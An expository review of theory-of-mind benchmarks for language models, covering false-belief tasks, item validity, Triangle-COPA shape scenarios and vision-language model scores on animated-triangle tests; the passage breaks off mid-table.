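# Theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models: moving shapes, generated dialogues and synthetic video

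## What a theory-of-mind test asks and how one is built

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals, intentions and feelings to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have tested it in children since the early 1980s, and in the late 2010s computer scientists began to adapt their tests for language models. A theory-of-mind benchmark is a fixed set of such test items with a scoring method for comparing models with each other and with people. Many benchmarks use artificial material, such as conversations written by a program or a language model, videos from a household simulator, or triangles that move about a screen, modelled on a 1944 film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models often match or outperform people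 on story-based tests but fail on simple modifications of the same stories, and that researchers dispute what the high scores mean.

Psychologists don't agree on what "theory of mind" means. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, asked 45 specialists for definitions and found two meanings in use. The term can mean the general ability to attribute mental states, or a particular way of exercising that ability, by applying everyday psychological principles such as "different people have different mental states". The panel recommended calling the general ability "mentalizing" (90% agreed) and keeping "theory of mind" for the narrower meaning (80% agreed). Benchmark builders mostly still use "theory of mind" in the broad sense.

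Theory of mind also covers more than belief. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) sorts benchmarks into seven categories from developmental psychology: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication such as irony and white lies. Belief has received by far the most attention, largely because of one experiment that used a puppet play.

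### The Sally-Anne test and orders of belief

*Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted its play from earlier work by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A child watches two dolls. Sally has a basket and Anne has a box. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

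The answer "in the basket" shows that a child understands what Sally believes, because Sally last saw the marble there and has no way of knowing it was moved. A child who says "in the box" has reported where the marble really is. Most children older than four say "basket", while younger ones usually say "box".

The belief has to be false for the test to work. Bloom and German (2000) explain why in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, using a simpler case where the chocolate is in the basket and somebody is looking for food. An observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict that the person will search the basket, without considering what the person believes. Predictions based on the chocolate's location and on the person's belief differ only when that belief is false.

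A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one because the task requires more than reasoning about beliefs. Bloom and German point out that the child must also follow two characters, remember both locations, and understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Experimenters add control questions that need no reasoning about minds. They also use the "false photograph" task, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child must say what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, even though it doesn't involve beliefs, so much of their trouble with the Sally task may come from a general difficulty in setting aside what is in front of them.

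"Where will Sally look?" is a question about first-order belief because answering it requires attributing one mental state. A second-order question is about a belief about another belief. Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2016), in *Second-order false-belief tasks*, analyse a version of the play with one addition. Sally, outside the room, peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble without Anne noticing. This version supports four questions.

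| Question | What it tests | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the marble at the start? | Memory (control) | Basket |
| Where is the marble now? | Fact (control) | Box |
| Where will Sally look for it? | First-order belief | Box |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look for it? | Second-order belief | Basket |

Sally's belief is now true, but Anne has a false belief about what Sally believes. The reasoning relies on what Braüner and colleagues call a principle of inertia: a belief persists until its holder gets information to the contrary. Anne knows that Sally saw the marble go into the basket and, as far as Anne can tell, Sally has learned nothing since. Anne therefore expects Sally to still believe the marble is there. The test-taker has to reconstruct Anne's reasoning about Sally as well as Sally's own. Typically developing children usually manage this after the age of six.

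The same analysis helps anyone writing new items because it separates two things a designer can vary. The first is whether the object moves or only someone's information about it changes. The second is whether both characters end up wrong about each other or only one does. The four best-known second-order tasks cover all four combinations.

### The parts of an item and the choices behind them

A benchmark item consists of some material, a question about it, usually a set of answer options, and a ground truth, which is the answer that counts as correct. A scoring rule turns the responses into a number. Readers can interpret this number by comparing it with the chance level, which is the expected score from random guessing, and the human baseline, which is the score of people who took the same test.

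The designer of a test chooses the material's medium, length, number of characters and amount of irrelevant detail. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey of benchmarks, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from short stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test towards conversations with many turns, and from text alone towards text with video. The question then determines which mental state is tested and the direction of the inference. BigToM, a set of stories that a language model wrote by filling in templates, has three types of question: what a character believes given what they saw, what they will do given what they saw, and what they must believe given what they did.

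Multiple-choice answers are easy to score but harder to interpret, because a model that picks the right option out of two may have guessed rather than reasoned. Open answers reveal more, but they need a grader. ToMChallenges used GPT-4 as its grader, and Chen and colleagues say that the quality of the grades may then depend on GPT-4's own theory of mind.

Ground truth can come from the program that generated the item, from a script, or from human raters. The plot of the Sally-Anne story determines the correct answer, but no plot can do that for questions about tact or sarcasm, and their labels are less reliable than they look. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, two of them theory-of-mind tests, and gave them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official label 69.7% of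 the time. They agreed 45% of the time on a task of telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, where guessing would give 50%. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. They answered with sliders instead of picking an option, which may explain part of the disagreement but can hardly explain a case where people lean the opposite way from the label.

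The keyhole story shows how much the scoring rule matters. A respondent who remembers every event but never considers what anyone thinks will name the marble's actual location when asked where Sally will look, or where Anne thinks Sally will look. This respondent answers three of the four questions correctly and scores 75%. ToMi, a template-based benchmark from 2019, introduced a stricter rule called story accuracy, which counts a story only if every question about it is answered correctly. Under this rule, the same respondent scores zero. Chance also falls, from 50% for a single question with two options to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 6.25%, for all four. A score of 40% is therefore below chance when questions are scored separately and well above chance under story accuracy.

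Designers have sometimes skipped the human baseline because they assumed people would get nearly everything right. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, advise measuring it and cite an experiment in which people also did worse on false-belief stories after seemingly trivial changes. Designers must decide whom to recruit, how many people to test, and whether to give them exactly the same instructions as the model.

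### Two requirements for a valid item

An item can have all these parts and still not test theory of mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic psychological tests and concluded that most do not require the participant to represent another's mental state, and that some involve no mental state at all. They proposed two requirements. The "non-merging" requirement is that the respondent's own belief must differ from the other person's. The "mentalizing" requirement (a narrower use of the word than the 2024 panel's) is that no simpler process can be enough to produce the right answer.

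*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of generated conversations, gives one example of an item that fails the non-merging criterion and one that fails the mentalizing criterion. In the first, the respondent and another person both believe that the television remote is on the sofa, and the respondent is asked where the other person thinks it is. The item fails because the respondent could answer correctly by stating their own belief. In the second, the respondent sees someone laughing and says that the person feels joy. This item fails because the respondent only needs to match a facial expression to a word.

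A version of the second failure also occurs in text tests. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. Anne's belief is false, so the example meets the non-merging criterion. But a model could answer "kitchen" merely because forks are usually in kitchens.

False-belief stories can meet both requirements if their writers avoid such traps, but other well-known tests do not. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, a study of adult test-takers that applies Quesque and Rossetti's analysis, is among the works that count both the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test and the standard animation tasks as failures, because recognising and categorising what one perceives may be enough to pass them.

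The verdict on animations matters for benchmarks built on moving shapes, because their designers have to show that a viewer can't answer the questions just by recognizing what a chase looks like.

Non-merging raises a special problem with language models, because a model normally receives the whole story or transcript at once. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) gives this "omniscient" position as a reason why many evaluations fail the non-merging requirement. Kim and colleagues treat the same position as the way to meet the requirement, because a model that has read everything must have different information from a character who has missed something. Which view is right depends on the item. The model's information differs from the character's when there is information asymmetry, meaning that some characters have seen or heard things that others have not, but it is the same when the character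 was present throughout.

The difference can be ignorance rather than a false belief. Bloom and German describe an experiment in which two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they named the toy and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been absent.

True-belief items, in which the character's belief is correct, show little by themselves, but mixing them with false-belief items makes a test harder to pass by rote. If the object in every story moves while the character isn't looking, a model can score 100% by always naming the original place. That rule scores only 50% if the character watches the move in half of the stories.

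### Why designers use artificial material

Designers make up their material partly because such balancing is hard to do with recordings of real life. A program that moves the marble in a story also records who was in the room, and that record determines the correct answer. With a recording of real people, someone has to judge afterwards what each person believed, and the people themselves may not remember.

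Artificial material also lets the designer control cues. A narrator may reveal the answer by saying that Carlos missed the move and so does not know where the apple is. A designer who generates the text can leave that remark out, or produce two versions of a story that differ only in whether Carlos was looking.

Having more questions makes it easier to tell skill from guessing. A model that guesses on 100 two-option questions will score between about 40% and 60% in 95 out of 100 runs. On 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 47% to 53%. Templates and simulators produce the larger set with little extra work.

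The last reason is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. Ying and colleagues consider it likely that the Sally-Anne items are in the web text on which language models train. New items are not yet in that text, whether a person or a program writes them, and the benchmark ToMBench uses items handwritten from scratch for this reason. But a program can replace a leaked set much faster than a person can. The protection is only partial, since a new story from an old template may be close to a copy. Hu and colleagues add that the makers of commercial models may train on test items that researchers submit.

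Building tests this way makes them less realistic. Chen and colleagues note that ToMi's language is simpler than real language, and that the video benchmarks in their survey use only synthetic household scenes.

### What following a real conversation involves

An example of what people interpret in everyday life helps show how much a test loses by simplifying its material. Four colleagues are having lunch. Peter goes out to take a call, and Karin tells Joan and Dave that she is resigning. Peter comes back and asks who will lead the spring project. Joan glances at Karin, Karin shakes her head slightly, and Dave says in a flat voice, "Oh, Karin, surely."

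An onlooker who had only the words would take Dave's reply as a plain answer. The tone, the glance and the shake of the head suggest that it is a cover story or a dig. The onlooker has to combine the words with these cues, because none of them is enough alone to show what Dave means.

The onlooker also keeps track of who heard what. Peter does not know about the notice, and the other three know that he does not. The possible nestings multiply quickly, and nobody works through them all. For one piece of news among four people, there are four states of knowledge, 12 beliefs that one person can have about another's knowledge (4 × 3), and 36 at the next level (4 × 3 × 3). *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) argues that people mostly rely on scripts, habits and common ground, and start to reason explicitly about minds when something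 does not fit. In its example, someone asked by a colleague to open the window gets up without thinking, and wonders about the colleague's motives only after noticing that the colleague sits closer to it. Part of the skill is judging when such reasoning is worth the effort.

Much of the remaining meaning depends on people's relationships and history. If Dave and Karin are old friends, he is probably protecting her secret. If she got the promotion he wanted, the same three words suggest a different motive. A stranger at the next table lacks this background, and so does a model given only a transcript with four unfamiliar names.

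Interpretations also change as the conversation goes on. If Karin turns to Peter a minute later and tells him herself, her earlier shake of the head looks like "let me do it" rather than "keep this from him". The onlooker also has to revise what Joan and Dave must have understood by it.

Some questions about the scene have no single answer. Sensible people who saw the whole lunch could disagree about whether Dave was being kind, and one person could reasonably say "somewhat". Ying and colleagues found both patterns in their data. Participants split into camps on some items, and on many they chose a middling rating and reported high confidence in it. They recommend comparing models against the full spread of human answers, and separating cases where the scene itself is ambiguous from those where people merely read the question differently. A benchmark with one correct option per item has to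 leave such questions out or mark only one of several reasonable answers as correct.

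## Two-choice questions about moving triangles

The characters in Heider and Simmel's film have no faces, voices or names. They are a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc that move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door. To make the film, Heider and Simmel placed cardboard shapes on a glass plate, took an exposure, shifted the shapes slightly and took another, until they had about two and a half minutes of film (*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, 1944).

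The large triangle fights the small one outside the "house" while the disc slips in. The large triangle then goes in, shuts the door and chases the disc. The small triangle opens the door, the disc gets out, and the pair shut the large triangle inside. When it gets free, it chases them twice around the house. They leave the screen, and the large triangle breaks the walls by hitting them repeatedly.

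### What viewers saw in the film

Heider and Simmel showed the film to three groups of undergraduate women. They asked the 34 women in the first group only to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people (two saw birds), and 19 women told a connected story.

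The 36 participants in the second group answered ten questions after being told to treat the shapes as people. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear, and 34 thought the large triangle broke the house in anger because the others had escaped. They agreed less about why the triangles fought. Half saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 blamed the large triangle's character, and one saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

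The 44 people in the third group watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more than the second group's. One woman described a prisoner escaping an executioner, and another described an allegory of Man, Woman, Evil and Fate. Running the film backwards changes only the order and direction of the movements, not the shapes or their paths, so much of the second group's agreement must have depended on the order of events.

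### From one film to 100 questions

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the motion produce which impressions, and deliberately set aside whether an impression was correct. A benchmark needs a way to judge correctness. Gordon (2016), in *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior*, gives two reasons why the film makes a poor benchmark. First, a program must recognise the actions in the images before it can interpret them, which takes effort away from the interpretation. Second, nobody has specified the right output, so there is no good way to compare two programs or tell whether one has improved.

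Psychologists have found ways to score free descriptions. In the Social Attribution Task, which *Social Cognition in Adolescents with Developmental Language Disorder* uses, participants describe a similar 76-second film. One score is the share of 20 key social features that a participant mentions, such as the large triangle being the source of the hostility. Participants can still answer freely, as in the original, but someone has to code every description, and talkative participants have more chances to mention a feature.

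Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon took the other approach in 2015 with Triangle-COPA. It is named after the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a text benchmark in which each item gives a one-sentence premise and two possible causes or effects, and the test-taker picks the more plausible one. Triangle-COPA has 100 short scenarios with the film's three characters and its house, each followed by a question and two answers. Every scenario comes in English, in first-order logic (a formal notation for who did what to whom) and as an animation. Torabian, Pyles and colleagues used the animations in a brain-imaging study, *Neural Representations of Social Interactivity* (2025), and report that they last from 3.9 to 28.7 seconds, with a mean of 11.1.

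The three forms deal with Gordon's first problem, since a researcher who wants to study interpretation can start from the logic and ignore the pictures. The two answers deal with the second. An answer counts as correct only because several human raters all chose it. Here are four of the items that Kalluri and Gervás (2017), in *Affinity-based Interpretation of Triangle Social Scenarios*, reproduce:

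| Scenario and question | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| A circle examines a small triangle from across the room. Why? | It is curious | It is angry |
| A triangle and a circle argue, and the circle leaves. Why? | It is annoyed with the triangle | It is happy with the triangle |
| Two triangles play together outside. How do they feel? | Happy | Angry |
| The circle nods at the triangle. Why? | It agrees | It disagrees |

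Requiring full agreement gives a firm ground truth, but it also guarantees the 100% human performance that Gordon reports. The rule also excludes the kind of question on which Heider and Simmel's viewers disagreed, such as why the triangles fought.

The items are about feelings, motives and relationships. None of the items that Gordon or Kalluri and Gervás print depends on a false belief, or on one character knowing something that another doesn't. They would fail Quesque and Rossetti's non-merging requirement, because the respondent never has to set aside a belief of their own.

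### Working backwards from a chase

In question 83, the two triangles are side by side when a circle runs past and pushes the small one, and the big one chases the circle. The two possible explanations are that the big triangle is angry about the push and wants to catch the circle, or that it is friends with the circle and wants to say hello. The raters chose anger. To choose it, a person has to assume that the big triangle cares what happens to the small one, which the scenario doesn't state. The logical version makes this slightly harder because it lists an approach, a push and a chase, in that order, but omits that the triangles were side by side.

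Gordon wrote a program that fills the same gap by abduction, which means reasoning back from what happened to assumptions that would explain it. The program uses axioms of the form "if this holds, that follows". An axiom such as "if one character is angry at another, it chases the other" is not always true, so Gordon added a condition to each axiom that stands for everything else that must hold, and gave that condition a probability. For anger and chasing, the probability is 0.2, so an angry character chases the other one time in five. Gordon wrote 136 of these axioms by hand, plus 116 entries with the prior probability of each kind of event or state, and set all the numbers by intuition.

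Four of the axioms offer reasons for a chase, and one of the 116 priors covers a chase for no stated reason.

| Why one character chases another | Probability in Gordon's axiom |
|---|---|
| They are playing tag | 0.2 |
| It is angry at the other | 0.2 |
| It wants to rob the other | 0.3 |
| It wants to scare the other | 0.5 |
| No stated reason | 0.01 |

The program starts from the observed events and looks up every axiom that could produce them, then every axiom that could produce those axioms' conditions, and so on for a few steps. It ranks the complete explanations by multiplying the probabilities of each one's assumptions, which it treats as independent.

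When a chase is the only observation, Gordon's program chooses the last row of the table, with a probability of 0.01, rather than inferring a story behind the chase. Explaining the chase by anger requires a reason for the anger. In question 83, the program uses the axiom that a character gets angry at whoever attacks someone it likes. Multiplying the probabilities of the attack (0.1), the liking (0.2), the anger given both (0.9) and the chase given anger (0.2) gives 0.0036. Assuming the anger without a reason would beat 0.01 only if the prior probability of anger were above 0.05.

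Once the push is included, the program explains both the approach and the push by assuming that the circle has the goal of attacking the small triangle. This takes four factors, whose product is 0.0015: 0.5 for having such a goal, 0.1 for the attack, 0.3 for the approach and 0.1 for the push. Because the attack is now already assumed, the angry explanation no longer needs an extra factor for it.

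| Observed events | Chase left unexplained | Chase explained by anger |
|---|---|---|
| Chase only | 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0036 |
| Approach, push, chase | 0.0015 × 0.01 = 0.000015 | 0.0015 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.000054 |

Anger was about a third as probable as no reason at all, and is now 3.6 times as probable. The last figure, 0.000054, is the one Gordon reports for the program's best explanation. It is used only to rank explanations against each other and doesn't measure confidence in the answer. Gordon (2025), in *Logical Abduction as a Computational Model of Narrative*, explains that the probability of an assumption is multiplied in only once even if it helps explain two events, so explanations that tie events together rank higher. This may be part of why the reversed film produced such varied stories, though nobody has run the program on it.

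To answer a question, the program ranks its best explanations, usually keeping ten, and picks whichever of the two answers appears in the higher-ranked explanation. It got 91 of the 100 questions right. In 56 of them, the correct answer was part of its top-ranked explanation.

Most of the nine failures occur because the search works backward from observations to their explanations. Seven concern how characters feel after an event. When the big triangle pulls the small triangle away from a hug with the circle, both are unhappy, but their unhappiness doesn't explain anything observed afterwards, so a backward search never finds it. Two questions, one of them also among the seven, involve something that doesn't happen, as when a triangle hesitates to open a door. The remaining question was too big to search in a reasonable time. In it, the big triangle and the circle each kiss the small triangle,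 wave and leave, and the right answer is that they are its parents.

The score of 91 is weak evidence of how the program would do on new questions, because Gordon acknowledges writing the axioms for these questions and calls Triangle-COPA a development set rather than a held-out test. A later version of the program used a list of 76 actions and 81 axioms to interpret the original 1944 film much as most viewers had, but Gordon writes that the same axioms would not produce human-like interpretations of any other film.

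### How far tone alone will go

Kalluri and Gervás tried a much simpler solver on the same questions. They rated 119 actions and states by how likely each is between characters on pleasant, neutral or unpleasant terms. For example, they rated arguing 0.50 for unpleasant and 0.25 for each of the others. The solver starts by giving each kind of relationship a probability of one third. One argument then raises "unpleasant" to one half by Bayesian updating (the actual solver also gives later events more weight). The solver then picks the answer whose words best fit the relationship. "Annoyed" fits an unpleasant relationship better than "happy", so the solver gets the question about the argument right.

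They removed 11 questions that contain a negation and 9 with only one character. Of the 80 left, the solver got 59 right and 8 wrong, and could not decide on 13. If it guessed on those 13, it would average 65.5 correct answers, or about 82%.

This is a problem for reading a high score as a sign of theory of mind. The solver does track some mental states, since liking and disliking are attitudes, but it has no representation of what any character wants, sees or believes. It would probably get question 83 right too, if chasing counts as unpleasant, since one answer is about anger and the other is about friends greeting each other. It fails where the mood between two characters depends on a third. In one scenario, the circle picks up the little triangle and runs off with it, and the question is how the big triangle feels. The big triangle and the circle haven't interacted, so the solver has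 no mood to go by and leaves the question unanswered.

### The same questions as text and as video

Language models can answer these questions without anyone writing axioms or rating words. Chemburkar, Feng and Gordon (2024) gave them to six models in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on the TriangleCOPA Benchmark*. The "basic" prompt contained the English scenario, the question and the two answers. The "rich" prompt added an instruction to treat the shapes as if they were real people. The "vision" prompt kept this instruction but replaced the scenario and question with frames from the animation. Only OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open-weight Llava-1.5 could accept images.

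| Model | Basic text | Rich text | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 90 | 100 | 64 |
| Llava-1.5 | 88 | 87 | 53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84 | 98 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 83 | – |
| Gemma Instruct 7B | 78 | 77 | – |
| Gemma 7B | 67 | 68 | – |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-4V's rise from 90 to 100 may come partly from fewer refusals rather than better reasoning. Chemburkar and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and GPT-4V, Mixtral and Llava-1.5 all refused several questions under the basic prompt. Scoring refusals separately from wrong choices would show how much the instruction helped the models choose correctly. Mistral's score fell by five points with the instruction.

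With only 100 questions, the video scores are imprecise. A score of 64% has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100), or 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 55% to 73%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 54% to 73%. Guessing would produce 64 or more correct answers about once in 300 attempts, so GPT-4V was getting some useful information from its input. It may not have been much, since a model that knew 28 answers and guessed the other 72 would also average 64.

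Llava-1.5's score of 53 is consistent with guessing, which would produce 53 or higher nearly a third of the time. The 11-point gap between the two models is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 25 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

The drop from 100 to 64 is far too large to be chance. The most likely reason is that whoever wrote the English text had already decided which of the shapes' movements were pushes and which were chases. Answering from the text therefore takes only social common sense, such as knowing that people get angry when someone hurts a friend, but a model given the frames has to identify the pushes and chases first. Chemburkar and colleagues found that both models had trouble even with basic questions about where the three characters were in relation to each other and the box.

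People don't find the verbs obvious either. In *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes* (Yun and Lu, 2025), 114 students watched 27 clips of two triangles moving for a few seconds. Other people had made the clips by moving the triangles on a touchscreen to act out a verb such as "hug", "follow" or "herd". The students chose from the full list of 27 verbs, and most clips drew several different answers. GPT-4o, working from sampled frames, also departed from the intended verbs and repeatedly chose the same few, mainly "follow", "avoid" and "hug". Some of the disagreement arises because the list includes closely related verbs, such as "follow", "accompany" and "lead", and a choice between two clearly different verbs would have hidden much of it. Still, the results show how much of the interpretation is already done for test-takers who get the scenario in English.

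The text and video versions differ in more than perception, because the vision prompt left out both the scenario and the question. It asked only which option seemed most correct according to the video. In question 83, the model would have had to work out that it was supposed to explain the chase. Putting the question back would create another problem, because "Why does the big triangle chase the circle?" reveals one of the events. The options also reveal some events. The correct answer to question 83 mentions the push, the small triangle and the attempt to catch the circle. Chemburkar and colleagues don't report how the models did with the two options and no frames, which is the obvious control.

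Seeing only still frames also handicaps the models. Each animation supplied the same number of frames at equal intervals, whatever its length. If that number were ten, the shortest animation would have a frame about every 0.4 seconds and the longest one every 2.9 seconds. A push could easily happen between two frames, and it is hard to tell a chase from a stroll in the same direction without knowing the speed. People who watch the animation see the motion itself, so the human score of 100% and the models' scores of 64% and 53% are based on different material.

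Contamination may also have widened the gap by raising the text scores. The questions are on a public website, and Chemburkar and colleagues could not rule out that the whole text was in the models' training data. Memorisation would help most when the prompt repeats the questions word for word. But COPA itself is no longer hard for language models. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) reports that scores rose from 60–65% in 2012 to almost 85% in 2019, and that some models were near-perfect by 2024, so high text scores on Triangle-COPA would not be surprising even without contamination.

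All six models date from 2023 or early 2024, and no Triangle-COPA results appear to have been published for models from 2025 or 2026. The score of 64 is therefore no guide to how a current model would do. Later work with shapes has mostly used other material, such as the simulated helping and hindering in *PHASE* (2021). The closest test of recent models is *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), which uses the Frith-Happé animations of two triangles and presents each clip as a single image tiled from sampled frames.

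## Describing animated shapes and inferring their goals

Triangle-COPA's English scenarios name the shapes' actions, but in two other tests viewers must work out the actions themselves. In the Frith-Happé animations, which the psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé developed in 2000, a viewer watches two triangles and then describes what happened. In PHASE, a set of 500 computer-generated clips, the viewer picks each moving shape's goal from a long list and says how the two shapes get on.

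### Coaxing, chasing and drifting

The Frith-Happé clips show a big red triangle and a small blue one moving about in silence. *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* describes a set of twelve clips, each 34 to 45 seconds long, with four of each type. The examples of mental interaction and simple goals below come from *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients*.

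| Clip type | What the triangles do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mental interaction | One triangle tries to change what the other thinks or feels | Surprising, coaxing, mocking, seducing |
| Simple goal | The triangles act on each other physically | Fighting, following, chasing, dancing |
| Random drift | The triangles move without interacting | Drifting about separately |

The clips of chases and fights serve as a comparison, because a viewer can describe them fully without mentioning what either triangle thinks. Someone who describes them well but struggles to describe the coaxing is therefore more likely to have trouble with mental states than with watching or describing in general. The drifting clips test for the opposite error, seeing a story where there is none.

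Raters score the descriptions on a rubric from *Movement and Mind* (Castelli, 2000), a brain-imaging study. The intention scale, from 0 to 5, measures how far the description treats the movement as deliberate and explains it by mental states. The appropriateness scale, from 0 to 3, measures how well the description fits what the animators meant to show.

*A narrative sequencing and mentalizing training for adults with autism* gives the example of a clip in which the small triangle tries to persuade the big one to move away from an exit. A viewer who says "they bump into each other and drift apart" would score low for both intention and appropriateness. "The small one is making fun of the big one" would score high for intention but low for appropriateness, because it attributes a state of mind but the wrong one. "The small one is trying to talk the big one into letting it out" would score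 high on both. For a clip of random drift, the best description scores low for intention and high for appropriateness.

The instructions don't tell the viewer to mention thoughts or feelings, so *Do animated triangles reveal a marked* classes the animations as a test of a person's tendency to attribute mental states. A viewer who saw the coaxing but described it literally may get a low intention score. This matters for language models because developers often train them to describe images factually.

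A multiple-choice version from 2011 asks viewers to classify each clip as showing no interaction, physical interaction or mental interaction. *Further developing the Frith–Happé animations*, by Livingston, Shah and colleagues, builds on it to create a quicker web-based test. The multiple-choice format removes the subjective scoring, but viewers learn from the options that a clip may show mental interaction, and guessing gets about a third of the clips right.

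### Nine models describe the triangles

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, tests nine vision-language models on the free-description version. (The other half of the study tests whether models can take another viewer's perspective.) The models saw twelve clips, four of each type, from a set that Dureux, Zanini and colleagues had re-edited to about 20 seconds each for *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets* (2023). The prompt asked what happened in the animation without using words about mental states. Each model described each clip three times, and three smaller language models scored the descriptions.

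Zhang and colleagues compared the models with typical and autistic adults, using average scores from a 2002 brain-imaging study with ten people in each group. The table gives the results for the four mental-interaction clips. The distance columns show how far each model is from each human average when the two scores are plotted as coordinates on a plane.

| | Intention (0–5) | Appropriateness (0–3) | Distance to typical adults | Distance to autistic adults |
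|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 3.31 | 1.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 3.64 | 1.93 |
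| **Average of the nine** | 2.31 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.73 |
| Typical adults | 4.3 | 1.7 | – | 1.84 |
| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | – |

The distances come from Pythagoras' theorem. For the average of the nine models:

- to typical adults: √((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) = √(3.96 + 0.58) = 2.13
- to autistic adults: √((2.9 − 2.31)² + (0.5 − 0.94)²) = √(0.35 + 0.19) = 0.74

The second figure is 0.73 if calculated from the unrounded averages, which Zhang and colleagues used. On the simple-goal and random clips, the nine-model average was closer to that of typical adults.

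The models in the table attributed less intention than the typical adults in the 2002 study, and they differed widely from one another. Zhang and colleagues present the human groups as reference points and don't diagnose any model. Being nearer to the autistic average is weak evidence that a model resembles autistic adults, because a blank description that scored zero on both scales would also be nearer to that average (2.94 away, compared with 4.62 from the typical average). Grok 4.3 is farther from the autistic average than the two human groups are from each other. On average, the models also talked less about intention than the autistic adults did, but their descriptions fit the script better.

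The size of that shortfall depends on which group of typical adults is used for comparison. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* lists averages from other studies of typical groups, which range from 2.73 to 3.8 for mental-interaction clips, all below 4.3. Four of the nine models fall inside that range. In that paper's experiments, calling the triangles "people" or drawing stick figures instead raised the intention scores for random clips to between 1.20 and 1.48 (before statistical adjustment), compared with 0.12 to 0.47 in earlier studies.

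The human and model scores may also be on different scales. The rubric in the models' test has a maximum of 3 for appropriateness, but some studies, including the one with the exit clip, stop at 2. Zhang and colleagues' reported distances imply that typical adults averaged about 1.8 for appropriateness on the random clips, where the models averaged 2.57. It would be odd for models to describe aimless drifting so much better than people do, and a maximum of 2 in the human data would explain the gap. Rescaling the models' 0.94 to a two-point scale gives 0.63, which puts them 2.26 from the typical average and 0.60 from the autistic average. The models would still be nearer to the autistic average, so a mismatch in scales wouldn't explain that result.

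### What the models had to go on

Each of the nine models received one picture instead of a video. The picture contained sixteen stills in a four-by-four grid, numbered in order and taken a little over a second apart. Stills that far apart lose most of the information about speed, as do the frames in the Triangle-COPA test.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of format by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is not one of the nine, the same clips as grids and as video. The grid and video scores were 85.8% similar, on a measure based on the average difference between them. But the test used only three clips, and some results look like noise, since a grid of 64 stills at the same resolution reached only 41%, well below the grid of sixteen. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the other models would have done better with video.

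Two further experiments changed the stills themselves. Four of the models, with one run each, saw the sixteen stills in reverse order or a single still from the middle of the clip. These are their average scores for intention, followed by appropriateness:

| Clip type | Normal order | Reversed order | One still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental interaction | 2.65, 1.08 | 2.56, 1.06 | 1.96, 0.73 |
| Simple goal | 1.96, 1.83 | 1.96, 1.67 | 1.98, 1.25 |
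| Random drift | 0.98, 2.19 | 0.81, 2.35 | 1.48, 1.00 |

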